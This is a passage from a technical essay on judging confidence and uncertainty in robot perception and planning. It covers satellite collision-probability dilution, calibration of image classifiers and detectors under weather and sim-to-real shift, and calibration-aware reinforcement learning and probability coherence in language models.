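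To measure disagreement, the software turns each description into an arrow of length 1 in a space with many dimensions, where arrows for similar descriptions point in similar directions. The uncertainty score is the logarithm of the squared volume that the arrows span. For two descriptions with a cosine similarity of 0.95, the squared volume is 1 − 0.95² = 0.10, and for a similarity of 0.3 it is 0.91. The software also lengthens an arrow if the model assigned a low probability to its own words. If the score exceeds a threshold, the model describes up to two more views in which the object is large and central. A language model then merges all the descriptions and gives priority to the later ones where they conflict.

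In recordings from an outdoor driving dataset, the software selected 6,324 of 18,298 objects for extra views. With at most two extra views per object, 92.3% of the objects marked as uncertain ended up below the threshold. Choosing objects by image quality brought 34.2% of them below it, and choosing at random brought 5.6%. The random method spread its extra views over all objects, so it probably gave most of the uncertain ones none. Infobae's *Un nuevo sistema del MIT permite que los robots detecten y corrijan* (2026) wrongly applies the 92.3% figure to all objects around the robot, while OKDIARIO's *Confundía una chimenea con una ardilla* correctly limits it to the uncertain ones.

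"Resolved" here means only that the score fell below the threshold. Zhang and colleagues didn't check whether the descriptions of those objects were correct.

It may not even mean that the descriptions agree. Adding an arrow of length 1 reduces the volume unless the new arrow is at right angles to all the others, in which case the volume stays the same. The extra length for uncertain words partly offsets this. But if a description's words have an average probability of 80%, the formula lowers the score whenever the description has a cosine similarity above about 0.57 to any earlier one. An appendix gives a different formula, under which the length never exceeds 1, so every extra description lowers the score, even one that contradicts all the others. The paper describes no correction for the number of descriptions.

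There is better evidence that the system improves the robot's memory overall. Accuracy on descriptive questions about the recordings rose from 71.1% to 76.1%. With other uncertainty measures built into the same system, the best result was 74.3%. The score also separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC between 0.75 and 0.85, but that test used ordinary image questions and a different vision-language model.

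In one of the paper's examples, the score fell while the description stayed wrong. The model described the first three views of a bike rack as a box, a trash can and a mailbox. It described a clearer view as a phone booth, the score fell from 0.891 to 0.822, and the merged description identified the object as a phone booth. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that several views can support the same mistake. All the descriptions come from one model, so they can share its errors. A VLA's answers to reworded instructions can share errors for the same reason.

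Disagreement between views is therefore a good reason to doubt a description, but agreement is much weaker evidence that it is correct. To find out what share of resolved descriptions are right, someone would have to compare a random sample of them with the actual objects. A sample of 200 would estimate that share to within about 7 percentage points.

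## Read a low collision probability against the quality of the data

A collision probability can be low because good data show that two objects will miss each other, or because the data are so poor that the objects could be almost anywhere. In the second case, better tracking might reveal that they are about to collide.

Satellite operators have worked this problem out in detail. For each predicted close approach, they compare the calculated collision probability with an alarm level, usually the 1 in 10,000 mentioned in the first section. Hejduk and Snow, in *Setting the Bar for the Replacement of the Probability of Collision Metric*, list NASA and the French and Japanese space agencies among those that do this.

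### Why worse data can lower the probability

Most close approaches last a very short time, so the software can treat them as a flat problem. It projects the relative position of the two objects onto a plane at right angles to their relative velocity. In this plane, d is the estimated miss distance and R is the sum of the objects' radii. They collide if the true distance is less than R. If the position error follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ in both directions, and R is much smaller than σ, the collision probability is approximately

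P ≈ (R²/2σ²) · exp(−d²/2σ²).

This is the area of the target, πR², multiplied by the height of the bell curve at the target. The table uses R = 5 m and d = 200 m. It gives probabilities per million, so the alarm level of 1 in 10,000 corresponds to 100.

| σ | Collision probability, per million | Highest possible at this σ, per million |
|---|---|---|
| 50 m | 1.7 | 5,000 |
| 141 m | 230 | 625 |
| 2,000 m | 3.1 | 3.1 |

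At σ = 50 m, the target is four standard deviations from the estimate (d = 200 m), so a collision would require an unusually large error. At σ = 141 m, an ordinary error could be enough. At σ = 2,000 m, the bell curve is so wide that hardly any of it falls on a target 5 m in radius. The probability peaks at σ = d/√2, which is 141 m here. Beyond that, worse data lower the probability, an effect engineers call probability dilution.

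*Satellite Conjunction Assessment Risk Analysis for “Dilution Region” Events* (Hejduk, Snow and Newman) describes how the collision probability typically changes over time. About a week before the encounter, the uncertainty is large and the probability is low. As tracking improves, the probability rises to a peak, and then it usually drops sharply because the objects are going to miss. If they were going to collide, it would keep rising.

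The last column of the table is R²/2σ², the probability for an estimated miss distance of zero. At σ = 2,000 m, even that estimate gives a probability of only 3.1 in a million, so the alarm can't go off whatever the trackers measure. For R = 5 m, this is true at any σ above 354 m. If the uncertainty differs between the two directions, as it usually does, the upper limit on the probability is R²/(2σ₁σ₂). A user should compare this limit with the alarm level before being reassured by a low probability.

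Overstating the uncertainty as a precaution can also make a collision look less likely. If an engineer doubles σ from 141 to 283 m, the collision probability falls from 2.3 to 1.2 in 10,000.

### The same calculation in a robot or drone

Balch, Martin and Ferson (2017), in *Satellite Conjunction Analysis and the False Confidence Theorem*, trace dilution to the fact that the positions that count as a collision form a bounded region. The uncertainty doesn't have to follow a bell curve, and the region doesn't have to be round. A ground robot or drone does the same calculation when it integrates its position uncertainty over a post, a tree or a person.

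Suppose a drone knows its horizontal position with a standard deviation of 3 m in each direction, and the combined radius of the drone and a mast is 0.5 m. The highest collision probability it can calculate for any one moment is 1.4%. A planner that rejects positions with a collision probability above 5% would therefore accept a position estimated to be at the centre of the mast. With a standard deviation of 0.5 m, the planner would reject the same position because its collision probability would be 39%.

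The problem is milder if the planner calculates the risk of the whole flight past the mast. Only the sideways error then matters, because the drone draws level with the mast at some point. A straight path aimed at the centre of the mast has a collision probability of 13% at σ = 3 m, above the limit. Dilution still occurs, but more slowly, and the probability falls below 5% once σ exceeds 8 m.

Dilution doesn't occur with a long wall if the software counts every position at or beyond the wall as a collision. That region has no far edge, so the probability rises towards 50% as the uncertainty grows. But if the software integrates only over the wall's 10 cm thickness, it counts a robot on the far side as safe, and large uncertainty again lowers the probability.

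More spread sometimes means less danger. Balch and colleagues imagine a satellite on a collision course that can only fire a thruster in a random direction. A stronger push gives it a better chance of escape. Similarly, a pedestrian who might walk off in any direction is less likely to end up at one particular spot on the robot's path. A blurred camera image also adds spread, but it doesn't change where the pedestrian is. If a planner combines unpredictable movement and poor measurement in one covariance, a low probability alone doesn't show whether the robot's path is safe.

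### How many real collisions the alarm misses

The alarm level isn't the share of collisions that the alarm misses. Suppose two objects are heading for a direct hit, so their true miss distance is zero, and tracking errors scatter the estimates around it. With the small-target formula, the share of these collisions that stay below the alarm level is

missed share = alarm level / (R²/2σ²),

up to a maximum of 100%. With an alarm at 1 in 10,000 and R = 5 m, it is 2% at σ = 50 m, 16% at 141 m and 100% from 354 m upwards.

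*Inference on the Miss Distance in a Conjunction* (Carpenter, Davison and colleagues, 2025) reports a simulation of 10,000 predictions for a direct hit, with R = 10 m and σ = 100 m. As before, 2% of them gave a collision probability below the alarm level of 1 in 10,000. Someone who took the alarm level to be the chance of missing a collision would underestimate that chance by a factor of 200.

Balch and colleagues did a similar calculation using the threshold of a NASA team that treated collision probabilities above 4.4 in 10,000 as high risk. That threshold would catch 91.2% of direct hits when σ is ten times R, 64.8% when it is twenty times R, and none when it is more than about 34 times R. They say that σ is usually more than ten times R.

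A lower alarm level misses fewer direct hits, but the share it misses still depends on the quality of the data. With SpaceX's level of 3 in 10 million and R = 5 m, the alarm would miss 0.006% of direct hits at σ = 50 m and 9.6% at σ = 2,000 m. At σ = 2,000 m, it would also go off for every estimated miss distance below 4.3 km.

### The false confidence theorem

Balch and colleagues argue that dilution is a symptom of a more general fault. They consider methods that turn measurements into a probability distribution over a fixed but unknown quantity θ, such as the distance between two satellites. Their theorem assumes that the distribution has a density, so no single value has positive probability, and that the density's peak is finite for almost all possible measurements.

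Under these conditions, take any true value of θ and any α and p between 0 and 1. There is then a false claim A about θ such that

Pr(the method gives A a probability of at least 1 − α) ≥ p,

where Pr refers to repeated measurements of the same θ. For example, there is always some false claim to which the method gives at least 99% probability in at least 99% of repetitions.

The proof takes a region around the true value of θ that is small enough to hold very little probability, which is always possible because the density is finite. The rest of the probability goes to the false claim that θ is outside the region. Suppose a robot is exactly 10 m from a door and reports its distance as a bell curve with a standard deviation of 30 cm. Wherever that curve is centred, it puts at most 0.27% of the probability between 9.999 and 10.001 m. The robot therefore always gives at least 99.7% probability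 to the false claim that its distance is outside that 2 mm range.

Nobody would use that claim to plan a route, and only someone who already knew the true distance could choose it. The theorem shows that such claims exist for every true value, but it doesn't show that a given claim of practical interest is one of them. Balch and colleagues say users have to check this case by case. Satellite collisions are a serious case because the small region, a miss distance below R, is fixed in advance and matters a great deal.

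The theorem also doesn't show that the probabilities are wrong on average. It holds one true value fixed and varies the measurements. It applies even to a distribution calculated from a correct prior, which is the distribution of true values before anyone takes a measurement. Probabilities calculated from a correct prior match the observed frequencies over many encounters. When Balch and colleagues conclude that "the frequentists are right and the Bayesians are wrong", they go well beyond what they have proved. (Bayesian statisticians assign probabilities to fixed unknown quantities, while frequentists assign them only to repeatable outcomes, such as measurement errors.)

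### Test whether a collision can be excluded

Balch and colleagues propose testing whether the data rule out a collision. The small-target formula contains a simple version of this test. Its second factor, exp(−d²/2σ²), is the chance that tracking errors would produce an estimated miss distance of d or more if the objects were heading for a direct hit. Statisticians call this a p-value. An operator who accepts an error rate of 1% treats an encounter as safe only if the p-value is below 1%.

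For d = 200 m, the p-value is 0.03% at σ = 50 m, 37% at 141 m and 99.5% at 2,000 m. Only the encounter with the best data, at σ = 50 m, passes as safe. Worse data always raise the p-value, so there is no dilution. If the covariance is right, the operator misses 1% of direct hits at every σ.

Carpenter and colleagues stress that a high p-value means only that the data can't exclude a collision, so a p-value of 99.5% doesn't mean that a collision is 99.5% likely. Under the small-target formula, the collision probability is the p-value multiplied by R²/2σ², which makes it 320,000 times smaller than the p-value at σ = 2,000 m.

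In Balch and colleagues' own version, the operator draws an ellipsoid around each satellite's estimated position and acts whenever the two ellipsoids come within R of each other. An ellipsoid that extends four standard deviations contains the satellite's true position 99.9% of the time. Both ellipsoids contain their satellites' true positions at least 99.77% of the time, however the errors in the two estimates are related. The operator therefore misses at most 0.227% of collision courses. Balch and colleagues present this figure as a cap on the collision rate over all encounters, which is true but very loose because few encounters are on a collision course.

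The main drawback of the p-value test is the number of alarms. In *Statistical Inference on the Miss Distance Compared to Collision Probability*, Elkantassi, Chavez-Demoulin and colleagues (2025) compared the test with collision probability on about 75,000 real encounters from NASA, mostly using data from about 12 hours before closest approach. A collision probability of at least 1 in 10,000 flagged 315 encounters. The p-value test with the same cutoff flagged 11,576, including all 315. Elkantassi and colleagues also prove that the collision probability never exceeds their p-value, so at equal cutoffs the test always flags at least as many encounters.

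Raising the cutoff to 10% reduced the number flagged to 5,246, but the test then passed 79 of the 315. None of the encounters in the data ended in a collision, so the comparison can't show which method was right about those 79. When Elkantassi and colleagues divided all the standard deviations by ten, the number flagged at 1 in 10,000 fell from 11,576 to 1,791. Better tracking would therefore remove most of the extra alarms.

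The accuracy of the stated error rate also depends on how the software calculates the p-value. Elkantassi and colleagues use an approximation that works when R is large compared with σ. In Carpenter and colleagues' simulations, a different formula fitted small targets better. By that formula, a test with a stated error rate of 1 in 10,000 misses about 1 in 1,000 direct hits, and a test with a stated rate of 10% misses 44% of them.

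Carpenter and colleagues also created artificial collisions by shifting the positions in 19,317 recorded encounters, and paired each with an artificial near miss. Both methods separated hits from misses well when the two were far apart, but the p-value did better when they were close. Half of these cases were collisions, so the result is a poor guide to the number of false alarms in orbit, where collisions are extremely rare. Carpenter and colleagues suggest a p-value cutoff of about 1% as a rough equivalent of the usual alarm level of 1 in 10,000. But by the small-target formula, the two rules agree only where R²/2σ² is 1%, which for R = 5 m means σ = 35 m.

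### The defence of confidence distributions

Cunen, Hjort and Schweder (2020), in *Confidence in confidence distributions!*, accept the criticism of the standard calculation but argue that a distribution can still describe the uncertainty. A confidence distribution looks like an ordinary probability distribution for the miss distance, but is built so that its intervals contain the true value at the stated rate.

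In their example, R = 2, σ = 2.5 and the estimated distance is 5. The standard calculation gives a collision probability of just under 5%. The confidence distribution assigns 22% confidence to a collision, which is the probability of getting an estimate of 5 or more if the true distance is exactly 2.

The difference arises because errors in two directions tend to make the estimated distance too large. On average, the squared estimate exceeds the squared true distance by 2σ². The standard calculation then spreads the probability around this estimate, which adds another 2σ². Cunen and colleagues simulated satellites that barely collide, with a true distance of 1.99. As the noise grew, the standard calculation gave higher and higher probabilities of a miss. The confidence distribution gave more than 95% confidence in a miss in only about 5% of the simulated cases.

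In *Response to the comment Confidence in confidence distributions!*, Martin, Balch and Ferson (2021) concede that confidence distributions can work for collisions, where the only question is whether the distance is below a limit. But they dispute the claim that confidence distributions are free of false confidence in general. In their test with a true distance of 2, the confidence distribution tended to give high confidence to the false claim that the distance was either below 1.5 or above 2.5.

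A robot can use a confidence distribution for its distance from a post to judge whether it will hit the post, but the same distribution may mislead it about whether it is outside the docking zone between 1.5 and 2.5 m. Martin and colleagues would replace the single distribution with a measure of support under which a claim and its opposite can both score low when the data are poor.

### Is a low probability right on average?

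Hejduk and colleagues, who worked on NASA's collision assessments, conclude that operators should treat a diluted probability like any other when deciding whether to move a satellite. They compare the situation to two cars in a large parking lot. If we know only that both are somewhere in the lot, they probably aren't next to each other, because few pairs of cars are. The researchers acknowledge that such a low probability doesn't show that the satellite is safe. But they want operators to assume a miss unless there is good evidence of a collision, because manoeuvres have their own risks and interrupt the mission.

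To see what is right about this argument, suppose that the true positions in one million encounters are spread evenly over a disc with a radius of 5 km, and that R is 5 m. On average, one of the encounters ends in a collision. If σ is 500 m, no encounter can have a stated collision probability above 1 in 20,000. The stated probabilities add up to about one collision, so they are calibrated over all encounters. But an alarm set to go off at 1 in 10,000 never does, so it misses every collision.

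With σ = 50 m, the probabilities are equally well calibrated, but the alarm now catches 98% of direct hits and goes off about 780 times. An exclusion test could catch the same 98% at σ = 500 m, but it would flag about 78,000 encounters. Poor data therefore lead to either missed collisions or many false alarms, even when the probabilities are well calibrated.

This defence depends on the true positions being evenly spread, because the standard formula implicitly uses a flat prior, which treats every relative position as equally likely. Morris, Hejduk and Newman, in *Issues with Satellite Collision Risk Aggregation*, call this assumption defensible when there is no reason to favour one position over another. But they point out that having no such reason doesn't make all positions equally frequent. The Hubble Space Telescope's collision probabilities from 2021 to 2024 combine to about 1.2%,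 but Morris and colleagues warn against reading this as 12 collisions in 1,000 repetitions of those years.

Carpenter and colleagues found that restricting the flat prior to the region that operators search usually makes little difference. Martin, a critic of the standard calculation, agrees in *False confidence, non-additive beliefs, and valid statistical inference* (2019) that anyone with genuine prior information should use it. A flat prior is harder to defend for many robots. A warehouse robot works in narrow aisles, so it is close to a shelf far more often than a flat prior implies, and its collision probabilities can be too low on average as a result.

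Hejduk and Snow complain that many proposals for replacing the collision probability cover only the theory and leave out the practical problems. Carpenter and colleagues call for a comparison on a very large database of past encounters. Collisions are too rare for a direct comparison. Carpenter and colleagues count only one missed detection so far, the 2009 collision between the satellites Iridium 33 and Cosmos 2251.

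Robot developers can collect better evidence by adding virtual posts to the map and letting the robot drive through them. They position the posts relative to the robot's path as real obstacles are. Before each pass, the software records its collision probability, and a motion-capture system then shows whether the robot would have hit the post. Developers can test calibration by grouping all the passes by stated probability. To find the share of collisions that the alarm missed, they can look only at the passes in which the robot would have hit a post.

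## Check how training and new conditions distort a neural network's confidence

A collision probability comes from a known formula, so an engineer can trace a bad value to the covariance or the prior. A neural network computes its confidence using millions of numbers adjusted during training. That confidence can be wrong because of how training works, or because the robot meets conditions that the training data didn't include.

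### How a network turns scores into probabilities

Most image classifiers end with a formula called softmax. The network computes a score for each label, which can be any number, and softmax turns the scores z₁, z₂, … into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + …).

Suppose a warehouse robot's network gives an image a score of 2 for "pallet", 1 for "person" and 0 for "shelf". The exponentials of these scores are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, and dividing each by their sum gives probabilities of 67%, 24% and 9%. The probabilities depend only on the differences between scores. Each additional point of difference between two labels multiplies the ratio of their probabilities by 2.7.

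The probabilities always add up to 100% over the labels on the list. If a dog walks into the aisle, the network still divides 100% among pallet, person and shelf, and any of them can get 95%.

Unfamiliar images can produce higher confidence than familiar ones. Many networks use a component called ReLU, which makes their scores change in straight lines far from the training data. Doubling the distance then roughly doubles the lead of one score over another. With two labels, a lead of 3 gives 95% confidence and a lead of 6 gives 99.8%. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) cites research that describes this as a core reason for overconfidence far from the training data. Camera pixels have a limited range, so a real image can't be arbitrarily far away, but nothing in the formula lowers confidence as distance increases.

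### Why confidence keeps rising during training

Training usually minimises the log score, the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the network gave to the correct label. Minimising this score pushes the network's confidence towards its accuracy, but only on the images used to calculate the score. A large network can learn to label nearly all its training images correctly, so its confidence on those images should be close to 100%.

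Suppose the warehouse network labels every training image correctly and 80% of new images correctly, and that the scores above are typical. Training can lower the penalty by scaling up all the scores. This doesn't change which label has the highest score, so accuracy stays the same.

| Scores | Confidence | Penalty on training images | Penalty on new images | Accuracy on new images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
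| 2, 1, 0 | 67% | 0.41 | 0.55 | 80% |
| 4, 2, 0 | 87% | 0.14 | 0.52 | 80% |
| 6, 3, 0 | 95% | 0.05 | 0.64 | 80% |

The network starts out underconfident and ends up 15 points overconfident. The training penalty falls throughout, while the penalty on new images, which is the log score for whether the top label is right, falls and then rises. A developer who watches only accuracy sees no change. It is therefore worth asking a supplier what the log score was on images kept out of training, and whether it was rising when training stopped.

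Overconfidence can have causes other than memorised training data, which the same review gives as the usual explanation. The review cites a proof that some simple classifiers, such as logistic regression, are overconfident even with few adjustable numbers and plenty of data.

### Older and newer image networks

In 2017, Guo and colleagues found that the image classifiers of the time were systematically overconfident. In 2019, Ovadia and colleagues reported that calibration gets worse under distribution shift, when a system works in conditions that differ from those it was trained or tested in. In 2021, Minderer and colleagues found that newer, more accurate networks were better calibrated and that their calibration worsened less under shift.

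*Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) found that this improvement did not continue. The study tested three recent networks and three older ones on ImageNet, a large collection of web photographs. ConvNeXt, a recent network, was right 86.2% of the time with an ECE of 0.094, while an older Vision Transformer was right 81.8% of the time with an ECE of 0.038. The recent networks were underconfident. A possible cause is label smoothing, a common training method that sets the target for the correct label at, for example, 90% instead of 100%. A network that learns this target perfectly will output 90% confidence even where it is always right.

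Underconfidence can make a shift in the data look beneficial. On a newly collected set of similar photographs, ECE rose by 0.016 to 0.051 for the older networks and fell by 0.022 to 0.037 for the recent ones. The shift raised confidence relative to accuracy in both groups. This offset part of the recent networks' underconfidence, so their ECE fell even though they made more mistakes.

These results are also a poor guide to a particular robot. On four sets of medical images, Hekler and colleagues found that convolutional networks, an older design, were consistently better calibrated than transformers, regardless of generation. Minderer and colleagues had found some of the best calibration in networks without convolutions. The buyer therefore still needs to test a network on images from the robot's own camera, even if it did well on web photographs.

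### Detectors in bad weather

An object detector has to find objects as well as label them, so bad weather can make it miss some. In *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026) trained five detectors on clear daytime driving images and tested them in fog, rain, snow and darkness. The table shows the ECE and the relative loss of mean average precision, which reflects both missed objects and false alarms.

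| Detector | ECE, clear | ECE, rain | ECE, night | Precision lost at night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8n | 0.016 | 0.014 | 0.014 | 58% |
| YOLOv8m | 0.020 | 0.016 | 0.014 | 53% |
| YOLO11m | 0.021 | 0.016 | 0.014 | 54% |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.202 | 0.284 | 0.256 | 50% |
| DETR | 0.438 | 0.548 | 0.579 | 63% |

DETR and Faster R-CNN were badly calibrated in clear weather and became worse when conditions changed. At night, at most about 35% of DETR's detections were correct for any type of object, so its calibration error must be mostly overconfidence.

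Measured by ECE, the three YOLO detectors were slightly better calibrated at night than by day. But ECE covers only the detections a network makes, because an object it misses has no confidence value. At night, YOLOv8n had a low ECE even though it missed 52 of 57 buses. It found 9% of them, compared with 49% in clear weather.

Large numbers of weak detections can also lower the ECE and hide overconfidence. Detectors can output hundreds of boxes with a confidence near zero, and these are well calibrated because nearly all of them are wrong. Suppose a detector outputs 900 boxes at 1%, of which 9 are right, and 100 boxes at 90%, of which 70 are right. The ECE is only 0.1 × 0.20 = 0.02, although the detector is overconfident by 20 percentage points on the boxes a planner would act on. Anyone testing a detector should calculate the ECE only for boxes above the confidence level at which the robot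 reacts, and also report the share of real objects the detector misses.

Mahin and colleagues attribute the losses solely to the weather, but their clear and bad-weather images come from different datasets, so the streets, cameras and traffic may also differ. YOLO11m scored slightly higher in fog than in clear weather (0.688 against 0.682), which suggests that the foggy scenes were easier in some other way. A clear-weather test on the second dataset would help separate the effects.

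A confidence threshold that works in one kind of weather can fail in another. Taylor (2026), in *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, tried to set a detector's threshold so that it missed at most 20% of objects. With one threshold for all weather, the detector missed more than that in fog. Separate thresholds kept it within the limit in every weather condition of the main test set, but false alarms ranged from 1.6 to 117 per image across the conditions in two datasets. A vehicle can't brake for 117 false alarms, so no threshold makes that detector usable on its own in the worst conditions.

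### Networks trained in simulation

Developers often train robots on rendered images because a simulator supplies the correct answer for each one. In *Assessing Calibration and Conformal Coverage of SAR Perception Models under Sim-to-Real Shift*, Argüello Ron, Cruz Ulloa and colleagues tested two networks for a search-and-rescue robot on rendered images of a disaster arena and on photographs of the real arena.

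The first network, which classified terrain, was 60.4% accurate on rendered images, with an ECE of 0.385, and 58.1% accurate on photographs, with an ECE of 0.403. It was overconfident throughout, so its average confidence must have been about 98% or 99% in both cases. The change to real images did little harm because the confidence was already nearly useless. The increase in ECE could be due to chance, since the test used only 52 rendered images and 72 photographs.

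The second network, a YOLO model that marks the area each object covers, labelled only 1.0% of the pixels in the photographs, down from 6.0% in the rendered images. Over the pixels it labelled, its ECE fell from 0.448 to 0.035 and its accuracy rose from 54.0% to 98.5%. Because these scores leave out the unlabelled areas, Argüello Ron and colleagues recommend reporting the labelled share of the scene along with accuracy and calibration.

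Spacecraft are a more extreme case because almost no labelled photographs exist of a particular satellite in orbit. In *Unreasonable Confidence from Simulator Misspecification*, Dolgov (2026) trained a deliberately simple network on 28,000 rendered images to estimate a satellite's distance and orientation. He then tested it on photographs of a physical model, some taken in soft light and others under a harsh lamp that imitates the sun.

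The best version of the network had an average orientation error of 18° on rendered images, 57° in soft light and 84° under the lamp, compared with 126° for random guessing. Dolgov calculated error bounds wide enough to contain 90% of the errors on rendered images. Depending on the version of the network, these bounds contained 21% to 38% of the errors in soft light and only 9% to 15% under the lamp. A guidance system that relied on them under the lamp could underestimate its error about nine times in ten.

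*Domain-Aware Conformal Prediction for Trustworthy Spacecraft Pose Estimation under Sim-to-Real Shift* (2026) explains why such bounds tend to be too narrow. The network makes larger errors on real images than on rendered ones, and if its confidence doesn't fall to match, bounds set using rendered images are too narrow for real ones.

Dolgov also varied the brightness, contrast, blur and glare of the training images to prepare the network for real light. This reduced the error in soft light from 67° to 57°. Under the lamp, the error changed by no more than it normally varies between training runs. Randomly altering the images helps with the differences the developer thought to imitate, and Dolgov's alterations didn't reproduce the lamp's hard shadows and reflections. A better estimator would probably make smaller errors, so the 9% figure applies only to this network. But a bound based on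 rendered images has the same weakness for any estimator.

Developers of most ground robots, unlike those of spacecraft, can photograph real objects at measured positions. A few hundred such photographs, taken across the lighting and weather the robot will work in, are better evidence of how reliable its confidence is than any number of rendered images.

### Word probabilities and stated confidence

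Some robots use a language model to plan their steps or describe what their camera shows. Such a model produces two different numbers: the probability it assigned to the words of its answer, and a confidence it writes out, such as "90%".

Word probabilities depend on wording as well as on facts. Asked where a mug is, a model might assign 50% to "shelf" and 40% to "rack" when both words describe the same piece of furniture. The 50% for "shelf" then understates the model's confidence in that location, which is 90%. Word probabilities can also overstate confidence when a model writes out its reasoning first. Once the reasoning ends with "so the mug is on the shelf", the answer is almost certain to be "shelf", whether or not the reasoning was sound.

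When a language model states its confidence, it generates a figure such as "90" the same way it generates any other word. The figure need not match the probabilities the model assigns to words or how often the model has been right.

In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) compared word probabilities with stated confidence for a model that answered questions by combining facts from several paragraphs. The model was right 63% of the time. Its word probabilities had an ECE of 0.36 and its stated confidence 0.37, so both were close to 100% on average. The word probabilities still partly separated right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.72, while the stated confidence scored 0.50, the same as guessing. In a similar test on mathematics, neither was much use, with AUROCs of 0.52 for word probabilities and 0.47 for stated confidence. A robot developer with access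 to both measures should test both.

### Why rewarding only correct answers encourages guessing

The model in that comparison had gone through reinforcement learning, in which a model produces many answers and training makes the highly rewarded ones more likely. For questions with a checkable answer, the reward is usually 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

Under this rule, an answer with a 10% chance of being right scores 0.1 on average and "I don't know" scores 0, so guessing never does worse than abstaining. Stated confidence doesn't affect the score, so the rule neither directly rewards nor discourages attaching 100% to a wild guess.

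Damani and colleagues, at MIT, changed the reward so that confidence counts. Their method, RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), subtracts the Brier penalty. If the model states confidence q, the reward is

1 − (q − 1)² for a right answer, and −q² for a wrong one.

If an answer has a 30% chance of being right, stating 100% confidence gives an average reward of −0.40, while stating 30% gives 0.09. Because the Brier score is proper, the average reward for an answer with probability p of being right is highest when the stated confidence q equals p. That highest average reward is p², which rises with p, so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

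The Brier score's upper limit matters here. With the log score, an answer that has a 50% chance of being right and is honestly stated with 50% confidence would earn 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average. The model could do better by giving an answer that is certainly wrong and stating 0% confidence, which earns 0.

### What RLCR changed

The experiments used Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model from Alibaba. The researchers trained one version on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, the multi-paragraph task above, after removing none, one or both of the relevant paragraphs from each question. They trained another on 15,000 mathematics problems. The model reasoned and answered, then wrote an analysis of its uncertainty and a confidence value. The table also shows results on other kinds of questions, averaged over six datasets for the first version and five for the second.

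| Training task | Reward | Same task: accuracy, ECE | Other tasks: accuracy, ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | before training | 39.7%, 0.53 | 53.3%, 0.40 |
| HotpotQA | correctness only | 63.0%, 0.37 | 53.9%, 0.46 |
| HotpotQA | RLCR | 62.1%, 0.03 | 56.2%, 0.21 |
| Mathematics | before training | 56.1%, 0.39 | 47.8%, 0.45 |
| Mathematics | correctness only | 72.9%, 0.26 | 52.5%, 0.49 |
| Mathematics | RLCR | 72.7%, 0.10 | 50.9%, 0.25 |

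RLCR greatly reduced the calibration error with almost no loss of accuracy. The ordinary reward also lowered the ECE on the tasks the models trained on, because accuracy rose while confidence stayed near its maximum. It made calibration worse only on other tasks, so the summary claim that "ordinary RL hurts calibration" is too broad. On HotpotQA, the ordinary model's Brier score was 0.37, the score a model gets if it always states 100% confidence and 37% of its answers are wrong.

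Much of RLCR's gain came from lowering its average confidence to the right level. Always stating 62.1% on HotpotQA would have given a Brier score of 0.235, and RLCR scored 0.21 (lower is better). Its AUROC of 0.69 shows that its confidence partly separates correct answers from incorrect ones, about as well as the ordinary model's word probabilities did.

The reward mattered more than the written analysis. Asking the ordinary model to analyse its uncertainty reduced its ECE on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34, while the RLCR model had an ECE of 0.09 even without the analysis. A developer can't expect the same effect from adding "consider how sure you are" to a robot's instructions.

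On unfamiliar tasks, RLCR's confidence was still off by more than 20 points. None of the tests involved a robot. Training a robot's planner this way would take thousands of plans with recorded outcomes, which in practice would have to come from a simulator. The planner's confidence might then fail on the real robot, as the satellite network's did.

Damani and colleagues sampled several answers to the same question and added up the model's confidence in each different answer. On unfamiliar tasks, the total often exceeded 100%, although only one answer could be right. RLCR reduced the excess but didn't eliminate it.

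### When success and failure add up to more than 100%

Contradictions of this kind reveal an error without anyone having to know the right answer. Cho and Koshiyama (2026), in *OptimismBench*, used them to test 16 language models from eight providers. They wrote 60 short scenarios, such as a student preparing for an exam, and asked each model separately for the probability of success and the probability of failure. The score for a scenario is

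P(success) − (100 − P(failure)), with both probabilities in per cent.

Fourteen models had positive average scores, from 4.2 to 16.6, and Cho and Koshiyama call them optimistic. Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had negative scores, −5.1 and −7.7, and count as pessimistic.

The labels "optimistic" and "pessimistic" are misleading. The formula equals P(success) + P(failure) − 100, so exchanging the two answers doesn't change the score. A model that gives success 70% and failure 40% scores +10, and so does one that gives success 40% and failure 70%. In the paper's opening example, a model gives a startup a 70% chance of success and a 15% chance of failure. Its score is −15, which counts as pessimistic even though the forecast looks hopeful.

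Cho and Koshiyama also report the average answers for six of the models, from a smaller set of runs.

| Model | Average P(success) | Average P(failure) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 57.3 | 55.8 | +13.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 54.2 | 55.5 | +9.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 49.8 | 56.4 | +6.1 |
| Gemini Flash 3 | 53.8 | 51.2 | +5.0 |
| Gemini Pro 3.1 | 48.1 | 55.6 | +3.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 43.4 | 48.9 | −7.7 |

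Three of the five "optimistic" models in this table rated failure as more likely than success. The paper acknowledges that GPT-5.4-mini's score comes from raising both probabilities "rather than directional optimism", but still counts it as optimistic. The test does show that the models are incoherent, meaning their probabilities contradict each other.

This is a fault because anyone who bets on such estimates can be led into a guaranteed loss. Someone who accepted GPT-5.4-mini's averages as fair prices would pay 57 cents for a ticket worth $1 if the student passes and 56 cents for one worth $1 if the student fails. Together the tickets cost $1.13 and pay exactly $1 whether the student passes or fails. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) gives the general argument.

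The test doesn't measure calibration, because its invented scenarios have no outcomes. An average score of 10 shows that at least one of the two sets of answers is off by 5 points or more on average, but not which one. A model can score zero and still be poorly calibrated. For example, a model that always answers 95% for success and 5% for failure is coherent, but it is badly overconfident if half the attempts fail.

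Incoherence may still be a useful warning. *Latent Coherence* (2026) tested seven leading language models with a different rule of probability and found that persistent incoherence on a question signaled a wrong answer. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) found substantial incoherence in forecasts about stock returns, and irrelevant details in the question could make it ten times worse. A robot's planner may have the same problem, because it often receives a long description of the scene that is mostly irrelevant to the next step.

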